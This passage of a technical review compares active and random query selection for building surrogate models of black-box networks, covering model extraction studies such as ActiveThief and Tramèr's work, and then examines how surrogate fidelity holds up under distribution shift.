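One can report a gain as extra fidelity at a given budget or as queries saved at a given fidelity. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, provide figures for both. In one experiment, the oracle was a network that recognises traffic signs, the student was a network of the same design, and the pool was 120,000 shrunken photographs of all kinds of things. They compared random sampling with k-center selection, which favours variety by picking candidates whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the inputs already labelled:

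| Queries | Random | k-center | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67.7% | 70.9% | 3.2 |
| 15,000 | 77.7% | 81.0% | 3.3 |
| 20,000 | 79.5% | 83.6% | 4.1 |
| 25,000 | 82.1% | 85.8% | 3.7 |
| 30,000 | 83.8% | 85.9% | 2.1 |

With 20,000 queries, k-center selection reaches 83.6%, a gain of 4.1 points. Random sampling would need about 29,300 queries to match that, based on a straight line between its last two results, so k-center selection uses about 32% fewer queries.

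Random sampling gains fidelity more slowly at larger query budgets. Between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, it gains a point for every 500 queries, but between 25,000 and 30,000, each point takes about 2,900. A rule that needs thousands fewer queries than random sampling late in the process may therefore add only a point or two of fidelity. If fidelity under random sampling has stopped rising, the saving can look unlimited even though the gain is tiny.

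### Networks copying networks

Pal and colleagues ran the same experiment with six oracles, three for images and three for text, at five budgets each. They used 10% of each budget for an initial random sample and 20% for validation. They then used the active rules to choose the remaining queries over ten rounds, and retrained the student from scratch in each round. Each oracle returned only a class, and the test data came from the oracle's own task.

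Besides k-center selection, they tested the entropy of the student's predictions and a rule called DFAL. DFAL changes each candidate slightly until the student puts it in a different class, then picks the candidates that needed the smallest change. These are the ones closest to the student's own decision boundary. A combined rule first uses DFAL to make a shortlist and then k-center to pick a varied set from it. Averaging the published differences from random sampling gives:

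| Rule | Image tasks: average gain | Ahead of random | Text tasks: average gain | Ahead of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.4 points | 9 of 15 | 1.9 points | 14 of 15 |
| k-center | 1.8 points | 14 of 15 | 2.1 points | 14 of 15 |
| DFAL | 1.3 points | 13 of 15 | not tested | |
| DFAL, then k-center | 1.8 points | 13 of 15 | not tested | |

Individual differences in these results are weak evidence. On film reviews, the surrogate trained with random sampling agreed with the oracle on 78.8% of test cases after 15,000 queries but only 74.7% after 20,000, so chance can shift a figure by several points. Entropy's largest gain over random sampling, 7.1 points, comes from that drop. The overall pattern is more convincing, because random sampling never came first in the 30 comparisons, though it should have about eight times if all the rules were equally good.

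Choosing queries therefore helped, but only by a point or two on average, and choosing by uncertainty alone barely helped on images. This is probably because the most uncertain candidates can resemble one another, so labelling more of them adds little information. Schmidl (2021), in *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning as a Proxy Measurement*, applied the same rules to five other network designs on the three image tasks. He also favours the combined rule, but concludes that it works efficiently only if the original network is highly accurate.

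### Readable students

Tramèr and colleagues tested simpler students with an oracle that returned only classes. Their adaptive method first trains the student on uniform random queries, then in each round queries points along the student's current decision boundary and retrains it. They compared this method with uniform queries alone and with a method that searches along lines for the oracle's boundary, much like the bisection between two patients.

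For logistic regression with two classes, the line search and the adaptive method, which both looked for a boundary, clearly beat uniform queries. The adaptive method did best, needing 827 queries on average to agree with the oracle on over 99% of inputs. With more than two classes, the adaptive method was again the best, but the line search was no better than uniform sampling, possibly because it had to divide its queries among several boundaries. The adaptive method also did best for support vector machines with curved boundaries, which are not readable.

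For neural networks, neither method helped much. With about 108,200 queries per model, the copies already agreed with their oracles on 99.2% of test inputs, which left hardly any room for improvement.

The logistic regression results show some of the clearest fidelity gains for a readable student. But the oracle was also a logistic regression, so the student could match it exactly, which a small surrogate of a network can rarely do. Uniform queries are also a weak baseline, as they were in Craven's experiments. Tramèr and colleagues did not try retraining on decision trees and expected it to work poorly because tree-building algorithms are greedy.

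Chandrasekaran and colleagues did try trees. They argue that copying a model through its query interface is the same problem as active learning with query synthesis, because the copier can send any input. Their tree experiments used the importance-weighted method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, started from uniform random inputs, and had decision trees as oracles:

| Data set | Queries | Oracle's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
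|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak survey | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Happiness survey | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

The copies have good accuracy, but on the steak survey the copy is 21 points more accurate than the oracle, which is a bad sign for fidelity. If both figures come from the same test cases, the copy must disagree with the oracle on at least 21% of them, so its fidelity is at most 79%. The comparison also has no random baseline, so we can't tell from these trees whether choosing the queries helped.

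*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023), a later method, combines three ideas from this field. It shortlists the candidates with the highest entropy, picks a varied subset, and then keeps those closest to earlier queries on which the student matched the oracle worst. The last step resembles AID, which also uses past contradictions to predict new ones. Karmakar and Basu trained a logistic regression student to copy another logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. With 1,863 images of letters as queries, the student reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the best of five other rules, including random sampling.

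With 959 photographs as queries, the results table gives 81.1% against 77.9%, while the text gives higher figures for both. Either way, the lead was much smaller than with letters. The paper also reports that the students' predicted probabilities were two to four times closer to the oracle's, by divergence, than with other active rules, but it doesn't report how often the classes agreed. A logistic regression on digits is hardly readable in practice, because 784 pixels and ten classes require 7,850 parameters.

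### How much better queries could add

Pal and colleagues also trained a student on their entire pool after labelling it, which gives a rough upper limit on what selecting from that pool can achieve. Averaged over the six tasks, agreement was 90.0% with the full pool. With 20,000 queries, it was 80.6% for random sampling and 83.2% for k-center selection, so k-center closed 28% of the gap between random sampling and the full pool. At the other budgets, it closed between 14% and 31%.

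The remaining 10% of disagreement may come from a pool that doesn't resemble the test data, from training that fails to find the oracle's weights, or from the limited information in the oracle's answers. It can't be due to the student's size, because the student had the same design as the oracle and could in principle have had exactly the same weights.

The third explanation clearly matters. When the oracle returned probabilities instead of classes, agreement after 10,000 queries rose considerably:

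| Task | Random, classes only | Best rule, classes only | Same rule, with probabilities | Full pool, classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91.6% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.8% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 67.7% | 72.7% | 86.9% | 93.7% |

On photographs, the best query rule added half a point of agreement, while using probabilities instead of classes added 13. On traffic signs, the best rule added 5 points and probabilities added 14, and 10,000 queries with probabilities gave higher agreement than any rule achieved with 30,000 queries that returned only classes. People querying their own network can often get probabilities with no extra effort, and using them is probably a better first step than improving the query rule. A small tree can also learn from probabilities by predicting their average in each leaf, but it may benefit less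 because it has only a few leaves to adjust.

### Budget, features and the pool

Any gain from choosing among a fixed pool must disappear at both ends of the budget, because all the queries are random at the start and every method has labelled the same inputs by the end. Between these extremes, the results from ActiveThief show no steady trend. As the budget rose from 10,000 to 30,000 queries, which was at most a third of the pool, the average gain from k-center selection was 2.6, 1.4, 2.6, 1.3 and 1.9 points.

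Results varied by task. On digits, entropy sampling's lead fell from 3.0 points to almost nothing as random sampling caught up. On traffic signs, entropy sampling trailed random sampling by 0.4 and 3.8 points at the two smallest budgets but beat it at the three larger ones. The student's uncertainty may be a poor guide to which inputs are informative while the student is still often wrong, although entropy sampling shows no such pattern on photographs.

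The number of features affects how many queries both methods need, but not necessarily the ratio between them. For a linear classifier with d features and an accepted error of ε, Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite results under which the number of labels needed grows roughly as (d/ε) log(1/ε) with random sampling and d log(1/ε) with active sampling. Doubling the features roughly doubles both, so active sampling saves more queries in total but the same proportion. Both results again require that an exact match be possible, and the active one also depends on assumptions about the input distribution.

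The number of features the surrogate has to use matters more. Suppose the network's label depends only on whether one of 1,024 independent numerical features exceeds a threshold. We can take two patients with different labels and replace half of the first patient's values with the second's. If the label changes, the relevant feature is in that half; otherwise it is in the other half. Each such query halves the number of candidates, so ten queries are enough to find the feature.

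Random sampling needs only about twice as many labels. After 20 random labels, ten from each class, the chance that a given irrelevant feature separates the classes perfectly is 2/184,756, so the chance that any of the other 1,023 does is about 1%. Once the relevant feature is known, active selection has a much larger advantage in locating the threshold, as in the bisection example. Features that matter only in combination are harder to identify, as REALITrees showed when its committees lost to random sampling early on.

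The quality of the pool can matter more than the query rule. Pal and colleagues also trained students on 100,000 queries of uniform noise. On small photographs, these students reached 10.6% agreement, about chance level for ten classes. Students trained on 10,000 random queries from the pool of real photographs reached 63.8%, and the best query rule changed that by less than half a percentage point. On short film reviews with two classes, however, random strings of words did nearly as well as real text, at 75.8% against 76.5%. Single words such as "awful" may reveal much of what that network had learned.

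Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that having data from the oracle's own distribution matters more for a copied model's accuracy than the rule for choosing queries. They explain why with a straight decision boundary through the origin. If the boundary stays straight everywhere, its slope is the only unknown, and two queries anywhere are enough to estimate it. If it bends outside the region of realistic inputs, queries there reveal little about the boundary inside. A copier who doesn't know where the realistic region lies has to learn the whole boundary, which in their example raises the number of unknowns from one to five or nine.

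Photographs may have worked so well as queries for a digit classifier in Karmakar and Basu's experiments because the oracle was linear, so even unrealistic inputs provided information about the weights it used for digits. A neural network can behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs, so its surrogate needs a pool of realistic inputs. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a uniformly random image has only a 0.00001% chance of falling within the CIFAR-10 distribution.

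### The comparisons side by side

None of the comparisons below meets all four conditions: the oracle is a network, the surrogate is readable, random sampling gets the same number of queries, and fidelity is measured. Weiss and colleagues meet all but the equal query counts. Only Craven compared new queries with relabelled training inputs, and his synthetic queries did not target uncertainty or disagreement.

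| Study | Oracle | Surrogate | Query rule | Baseline | Budget | Gain | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Recurrent networks | Automata | Conflict with a second automaton | Random sequences | 400 seconds each | 5.8 and 12.9 points | Fidelity |
| Craven | Networks | Trees | Synthetic queries | Relabelled training inputs | Unequal | Better in three of six tasks, clearly worse in one | Fidelity |
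| Zhou and colleagues | Networks and four other models | Trees | Committee | Support vector machine that favours small trees | Up to 10% of training cases | 0.7 points | Fidelity |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Near the student's boundary | Uniform inputs | Scaled to model size | Clearly better | Fidelity |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Networks | Networks | Near the student's boundary | Uniform inputs | Up to about 108,200 | Little | Fidelity |
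| Pal and colleagues | Networks | Networks | Entropy | Random from pool | 10,000 to 30,000 | 1.1 points on average | Fidelity |
| Pal and colleagues | Networks | Networks | k-center | Random from pool | 10,000 to 30,000 | 2.0 points on average | Fidelity |
| Junqué de Fortuny and Martens | Networks, support vector machines, forests | Trees and rules | ALPA | Ordinary rule induction | Unequal | Significantly better | Fidelity and accuracy |
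| Arzamasov and colleagues | Forests, boosted trees | Small trees | ALPA's generator | Original training points, true labels | Up to 1,000 extra points | Tended to be worse | Accuracy |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Recorded labels | Trees | Committee of near-optimal trees | Random from pool | Until a target accuracy | Typically less than half the labels | Accuracy |
| Karmakar and Basu | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Marich | Best of five rules | 959 and 1,863 | 3.1 and 21.4 points | Accuracy |
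| Hoang and colleagues | Network | Partly readable logistic model | AID | Random records | Up to 5,000 | Better on six outcomes | Ranking of true diagnoses |
| Slack and colleagues | Image network | Local linear model | Predictive variance | Random perturbations | 2,000 | Up to twice as fast | Convergence |
| Chugh and colleagues | Forests and networks | Local linear model | EAGLE | BayesLIME | 500 | 22% to 38% fewer queries | Information about coefficients |
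| Éltető and colleagues | Simulated learners | Sparse networks | Committee | Random schedules | Up to 1,000 experiments | 5 to 10 times fewer experiments | Recovered structure and predictions |

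## Fidelity when the inputs change

Many of the fidelity gains reported so far were measured on test inputs that resemble the ones the original model was built for. But the inputs can change while both models stay the same. For example, a hospital may fit a tree to its neural network using last year's patients, and still use that tree after it opens a clinic in a different town with different patients.

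### How far fidelity can fall

When the input distribution changes from P to Q, the set D of inputs on which the surrogate S and the network f disagree stays the same. Fidelity, the probability that S(x) = f(x) for an input x drawn from the current distribution, therefore changes from 1 − P(D) to 1 − Q(D). High fidelity under P shows only that P rarely produces inputs in D.

Suppose that no input is more than W times as likely under Q as under P. Then Q(D) is at most W times P(D), so

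fidelity under Q ≥ 1 − W × (1 − fidelity under P)

If fidelity was 0.95 and no kind of patient has become more than three times as common, fidelity is still at least 0.85. In the earlier nursing-home example, patients over eighty rose from 2% to 60% of the population, so W is 30 and the bound is 1 − 30 × 0.02 = 0.40, which equals the actual fidelity.

The guarantee weakens quickly as W grows. With W = 10, a guaranteed fidelity of 0.95 after the shift requires 0.995 before it. If the surrogate and the network agree on all 1,000 test inputs, the disagreement rate before the shift is at most 0.3% (with 95% confidence), but the upper limit after the shift is 3%. W can also be large when each change looks small. If one value of each of five independent features becomes twice as common, the combination of those five values becomes 32 times as common.

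If Q produces inputs that P never does, W is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. For example, if a tenth of the new clinic's patients are children and the hospital treated only adults, the tree could be wrong about every child, and no test on the hospital's patients would show it.

### When no surrogate is best for both distributions

In the two-interval example, the network returns class 1 for inputs from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 1, and the surrogate is a single threshold. Suppose the inputs, which were uniform between 0 and 1, are now uniform between 0.15 and 0.35. The threshold at 0.6 predicts class 0 for all the new inputs, but the network returns class 1 for the half between 0.2 and 0.3, so the threshold's fidelity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The threshold at 0.2 is wrong only above 0.3, which is a quarter of the new range, so its fidelity rises from 0.7 to 0.75.

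Each threshold is best for its own distribution, so no query rule can produce a surrogate of this size that is best for both, however many labels it collects. If more than four ninths of future inputs come from the narrow range, 0.2 is better overall. Otherwise, 0.6 is better.

Extra leaves change the choice:

| Surrogate | Leaves | Fidelity from 0 to 1 | Fidelity from 0.15 to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
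| Class 1 above 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Class 1 above 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Class 1 below 0.3 and above 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Class 1 from 0.2 to 0.3 only | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Same as the network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A tree with three leaves can match the network perfectly on the narrow range, but its fidelity on the full range is then only 0.6. A fourth leaf removes this trade-off.

A tree with four leaves can still fail if its labels don't cover the new region. Suppose only 1% of the original inputs fall between 0.15 and 0.35, spread evenly. A hundred random queries then miss the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. If the queries miss it, the tree predicts class 0 there. Its fidelity on the original inputs can still be 0.995, but it drops to 0.5 when the inputs move. Better queries would fix this, because the tree has unused leaves.

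However, as with the narrow strip in the bisection example, most query rules would not favor inputs there. Something other than the score has to direct queries to the region, such as a pool that contains many inputs from it.

### Features that stop moving together

A shift can also remove the correlation between features without changing each feature's own distribution. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two perfectly correlated features. The black box predicts class 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the surrogate does so when x₁ is at least zero. The two agree on every input, although the surrogate uses the wrong feature. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls from 1 to 0.5.

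A weaker correlation between the two features also hides much of the difference between the models. If both features follow a bell curve centred on zero with correlation ρ, the two models agree with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 95.5% for a correlation of 0.99, 85.6% for 0.9 and 66.7% for 0.5.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a general problem of explanations based on inputs and outputs. Several explanations can fit the observed data equally well and still diverge on unseen data. When x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated, the two surrogates agree on every original input, so no scoring rule can choose between them from a pool of those inputs. A committee with one tree that splits on x₁ and another that splits on x₂ would never disagree on that pool.

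Query synthesis can distinguish the two surrogates. If a generator draws each feature separately, as TREPAN does, the surrogates disagree on half of its inputs. Some of the generated inputs combine features unrealistically, which is a weakness when the inputs don't change, but here only those combinations show which feature the network uses.

### Pools, synthetic inputs and anticipated shifts

In the nursing-home example, the source of the queries matters a great deal. Suppose the hospital has a pool of 5,000 patients, including 100 (2%) over eighty, and a budget of 500 queries. Random sampling would label about ten of these older patients. An active rule could label all 100 if the tree is uncertain about them. No pool-based rule could label more than that, or any at all if the pool contained nobody over eighty.

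A generator can produce any number of patients over eighty, but it learned mainly from younger patients, so it may give the older ones the blood pressure and medication of fifty-year-olds. The network's predictions for these synthetic patients may not resemble its predictions for real nursing-home residents.

Such points do the most harm when the surrogate is small. Suppose that real inputs in the two-interval example have always been between 0.15 and 0.35, and a generator spreads its queries evenly from 0 to 1. Four fifths of the labels then describe inputs that never occur. A surrogate fitted to all the labels puts its threshold at 0.6 and has a fidelity of 0.5 on real inputs, whereas one fitted only to labels for real inputs would put it at 0.2 and have a fidelity of 0.75. The loss is larger with three leaves, because the best tree for real inputs has a fidelity of 1 on those inputs, while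 the best tree for the generator's inputs still has 0.5.

Active selection can make this worse. For example, a rule that picks the synthetic candidate where a Gaussian process has the highest variance tends to choose points in the emptiest parts of the input space. Choosing from a pool of real inputs instead limits this.

The third option is to sample from the inputs one expects after the shift. If the hospital can obtain nursing-home records, it can draw all 500 queries from them, about 300 of which would be for patients over eighty. If it wants one tree for both places, it can mix the two sources and use importance weights to set how much each counts. This depends on guessing the shift correctly. A small tree fitted for a nursing home may do worse at the hospital and no better at a children's clinic.

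### When the surrogate causes the shift

In control tasks, the shift is partly predictable because the surrogate brings it about. A controller observes a state, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole balanced on it, and chooses an action that affects the next state. If a tree replaces the network and makes one mistake, it may reach states that never occurred while the network was in control. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, collect labels for exactly those states. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

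1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the network which action it would take in each of these states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Resample the data so that states where a wrong action is costly appear more often.
5. Fit a new tree and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

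The weight in step 4 is the difference in expected future reward between the best and the worst action. A state where the worst action loses 50 points is 50 times as likely to be drawn as one where it loses 1 point. Steps 2 and 3 come from an earlier algorithm, DAgger, which doesn't use these weights.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of DAgger's, and got perfect scores at balancing the pole and on two versions of the video game Pong. A tree with hundreds of nodes is still hard to read, but the aim was to prove properties of the controller by computer. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later reported that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

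An earlier experiment, from Bastani and colleagues' 2017 work on tree extraction, comes closer to comparing queries under shift. They fitted two 31-node trees to a network-style control policy for the cart-pole task. One tree used their method's random synthetic points, and the baseline used points sampled from the training set. The first tree agreed with the policy on 86.8% of test states and the baseline on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the first earned a reward of 190.0 and the baseline 35.6, compared with 200 for the original policy.

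A gap of three percentage points on recorded states therefore came with a fivefold difference in reward. The baseline tree may have drifted into states its labels didn't cover, or its few extra errors may have occurred at critical moments. The difference in reward doesn't show which explanation is right, and ranking surrogates by reward can even reverse their order by fidelity. The VIPER paper constructs a task in which a controller that almost always agrees with the network earns no reward, while one that often disagrees earns nearly the full reward. The 2017 experiment also used different numbers of labels for the two trees.

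### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, directly measured fidelity under shift in small transformers, which are sequence-processing networks that use "attention heads" to select which earlier positions matter for the next prediction. Each simplified model was a copy of the network with part of an attention head replaced by something easier to interpret, not a surrogate fitted to the network's answers. Two of the simplifications changed the internal vectors that a head compares. One kept only the main directions in which the vectors vary, and the other replaced each vector with the centre of a cluster. They computed the directions and the cluster centres from 1,000 training sequences.

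One network learned to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. When Friedman and colleagues cut the vectors in one attention head from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often predicted something different. Agreement was also lower on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

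Only part of this result reflects a distribution shift. The test sentences with familiar patterns were much shorter than typical training sentences. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh sentences from the training distribution, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with unfamiliar patterns. The near-perfect agreement on familiar patterns therefore came from an unusually easy test set, and the simplified model was already less faithful on ordinary inputs. Deeper nesting is a clearer case of shift because the network never saw it in training.

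A third simplification made the head attend to a single position. It matched the network on every test set except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. An auditor relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy on those inputs.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps were largest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. In another task, translating instructions into commands, longer sequences lowered agreement slightly, but new combinations with a familiar verb did not.

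Some shifts therefore reduce fidelity, namely those where the new inputs depend on something the simplification left out, so that Q puts more weight on the set D. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplifications on shifted data might narrow some of the gaps. They also warn that even then, an important feature may vary too little to survive the simplification, because the simplification's capacity is limited. They tested neither possibility.

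A small study of an ordinary surrogate found that fidelity depended on the direction of the shift. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear model to a network that predicts California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions both in those areas and in the richest tenth, but only 29% in the poorest tenth. This score depends on how much the network's predictions vary within each group, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean larger errors. In the richest areas, the surrogate also predicted true prices better than the network did, although its fidelity had hardly changed.

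### Surrogates fitted to withstand shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to prevent such drops with a method called ROPE. Ordinary fitting minimises the average loss between the surrogate and the black box on the original inputs. ROPE also moves each input x by a small change δ and minimises

average over x of the largest loss(S(x + δ), f(x + δ))

The allowed changes affect only a few features by limited amounts. For linear surrogates, ROPE uses gradients to look for the most damaging change to each input. For rules, it tries randomly selected changes and keeps the worst. This is similar to querying where the surrogate contradicts the network, except that the inputs are altered copies of real ones. The search can take many labels; with ten changes per patient, for example, 20,000 patients would need 200,000 queries. The paper doesn't compare methods at equal query budgets.

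Choosing a surrogate by its worst-case fidelity can lower fidelity on familiar inputs. In the two-interval example, worst-case fidelity is 0.5 for the threshold at 0.6 and 0.7 for the threshold at 0.2. Choosing by worst case would therefore mean using the threshold at 0.2, whose fidelity on the original range is 20 points lower.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on records of about 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each data set came from two places, such as two states. They fitted the surrogates to one place and measured fidelity there and in the other. The fairest comparison for a single readable surrogate is between ROPE's decision set (an unordered collection of if-then rules) and MUSE, an earlier method that also produces rules. Averaging the published results over the three data sets gives:

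| Black box | MUSE, original place | MUSE, new place | ROPE, original place | ROPE, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

For the network, ROPE lost six points of fidelity in the original place and gained seven in the new one. The results varied widely by dataset: it lost 11 points and gained two on the bail data, but lost one and gained 12 on the school data. For the support vector machine, ROPE lost less than one point and gained 17. Rules could already match that model much more closely, which fits the idea that making a surrogate robust reduces its fidelity in the original place only slightly when it has capacity to spare.

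Lakkaraju and colleagues emphasise the percentage by which fidelity drops, but this can make a poor surrogate look good. On the school data, ROPE's single logistic regression had a fidelity of 0.57 in both places, so its drop was zero. With two classes, a surrogate that always gives the network's more common answer already has a fidelity of at least 0.5.

They also conclude that ROPE doesn't sacrifice fidelity on the original data, but that is true only of the versions that divide the inputs into clusters and fit a separate surrogate to each. With the network as the black box, the clustered logistic regressions had fidelities of 0.74, 0.69 and 0.76 in the new places, compared with 0.64, 0.57 and 0.69 for the same number of LIME models, and they did at least as well in the original places. The experiment didn't include clustered models fitted without the worst-case search, so the clusters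 may account for some of the gain.

*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also addresses distribution shift, but its surrogate is itself a neural network. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) finds the largest difference between a model and a trusted reference over a set meant to cover all conceivable inputs, so it doesn't need to choose an input distribution. The largest difference can reveal a serious disagreement, but it doesn't measure how often disagreements occur.

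*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) grows a surrogate tree using inputs from both distributions to explain why a model's average prediction has changed, for example why a bank now approves more loans. Splits are usually chosen to make the model's answers similar within each leaf. Here they are chosen to make the model's average answer in each leaf the same under P and Q, so that changes in the size of the leaves account for the overall change. For a network that predicts diabetes, a tree with ten leaves left 8.1% of the change unexplained, compared with 73% for a tree grown with the usual rule. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, trees with eight leaves left less than 6% unexplained on average.

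However, these trees may not be faithful to the network. If the network puts half the patients in a leaf at high risk both before and after the shift, that leaf adds nothing to the unexplained part, but any single prediction for the leaf disagrees with the network for half of those patients. The result shows that the best way to grow a small tree depends on the question the tree is meant to answer, even when the labelled inputs stay the same.

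### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared active with random queries for a readable surrogate of a network and then measured fidelity under a shift. ROPE's tests include a network, readable surrogates and real shifts, but no equal budgets. The census data that Bewley and colleagues used would suit such an experiment, because they cover every US state over five years:

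1. Train a network on one state and year, and choose another state or year as the new distribution.
2. Prepare three sources of candidates: the original records, synthetic inputs based on them, and a mixture of original and new records.
3. From each source, choose 500, 2,000 or 10,000 queries at random, by the surrogate's uncertainty, by committee disagreement and by expected contradiction. Count every label used for scoring.
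4. Fit trees with at most eight or 32 leaves, using the same algorithm throughout. Include a tree fitted to the relabelled training set, with random queries added or removed to match the budget.
5. Measure fidelity on 4,000 fresh inputs from each distribution, using the same inputs for all trees.
6. Fit further trees of both sizes to a very large labelled sample from the new distribution, to estimate the best fidelity each size can reach there.

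Comparing the rules within one source would measure the effect of the choice of queries, and comparing random queries across sources would measure the effect of access to new inputs. If active queries helped larger trees after the shift but harmed smaller ones, the smaller trees' limited capacity would be the likely reason. If on 3% of the test inputs exactly one of two trees agreed with the network, the standard error of the difference in their fidelity would be about 0.27 percentage points. Repeating the experiment over 50 pairs of states and years would show whether a gain holds across shifts or comes from a few of them.
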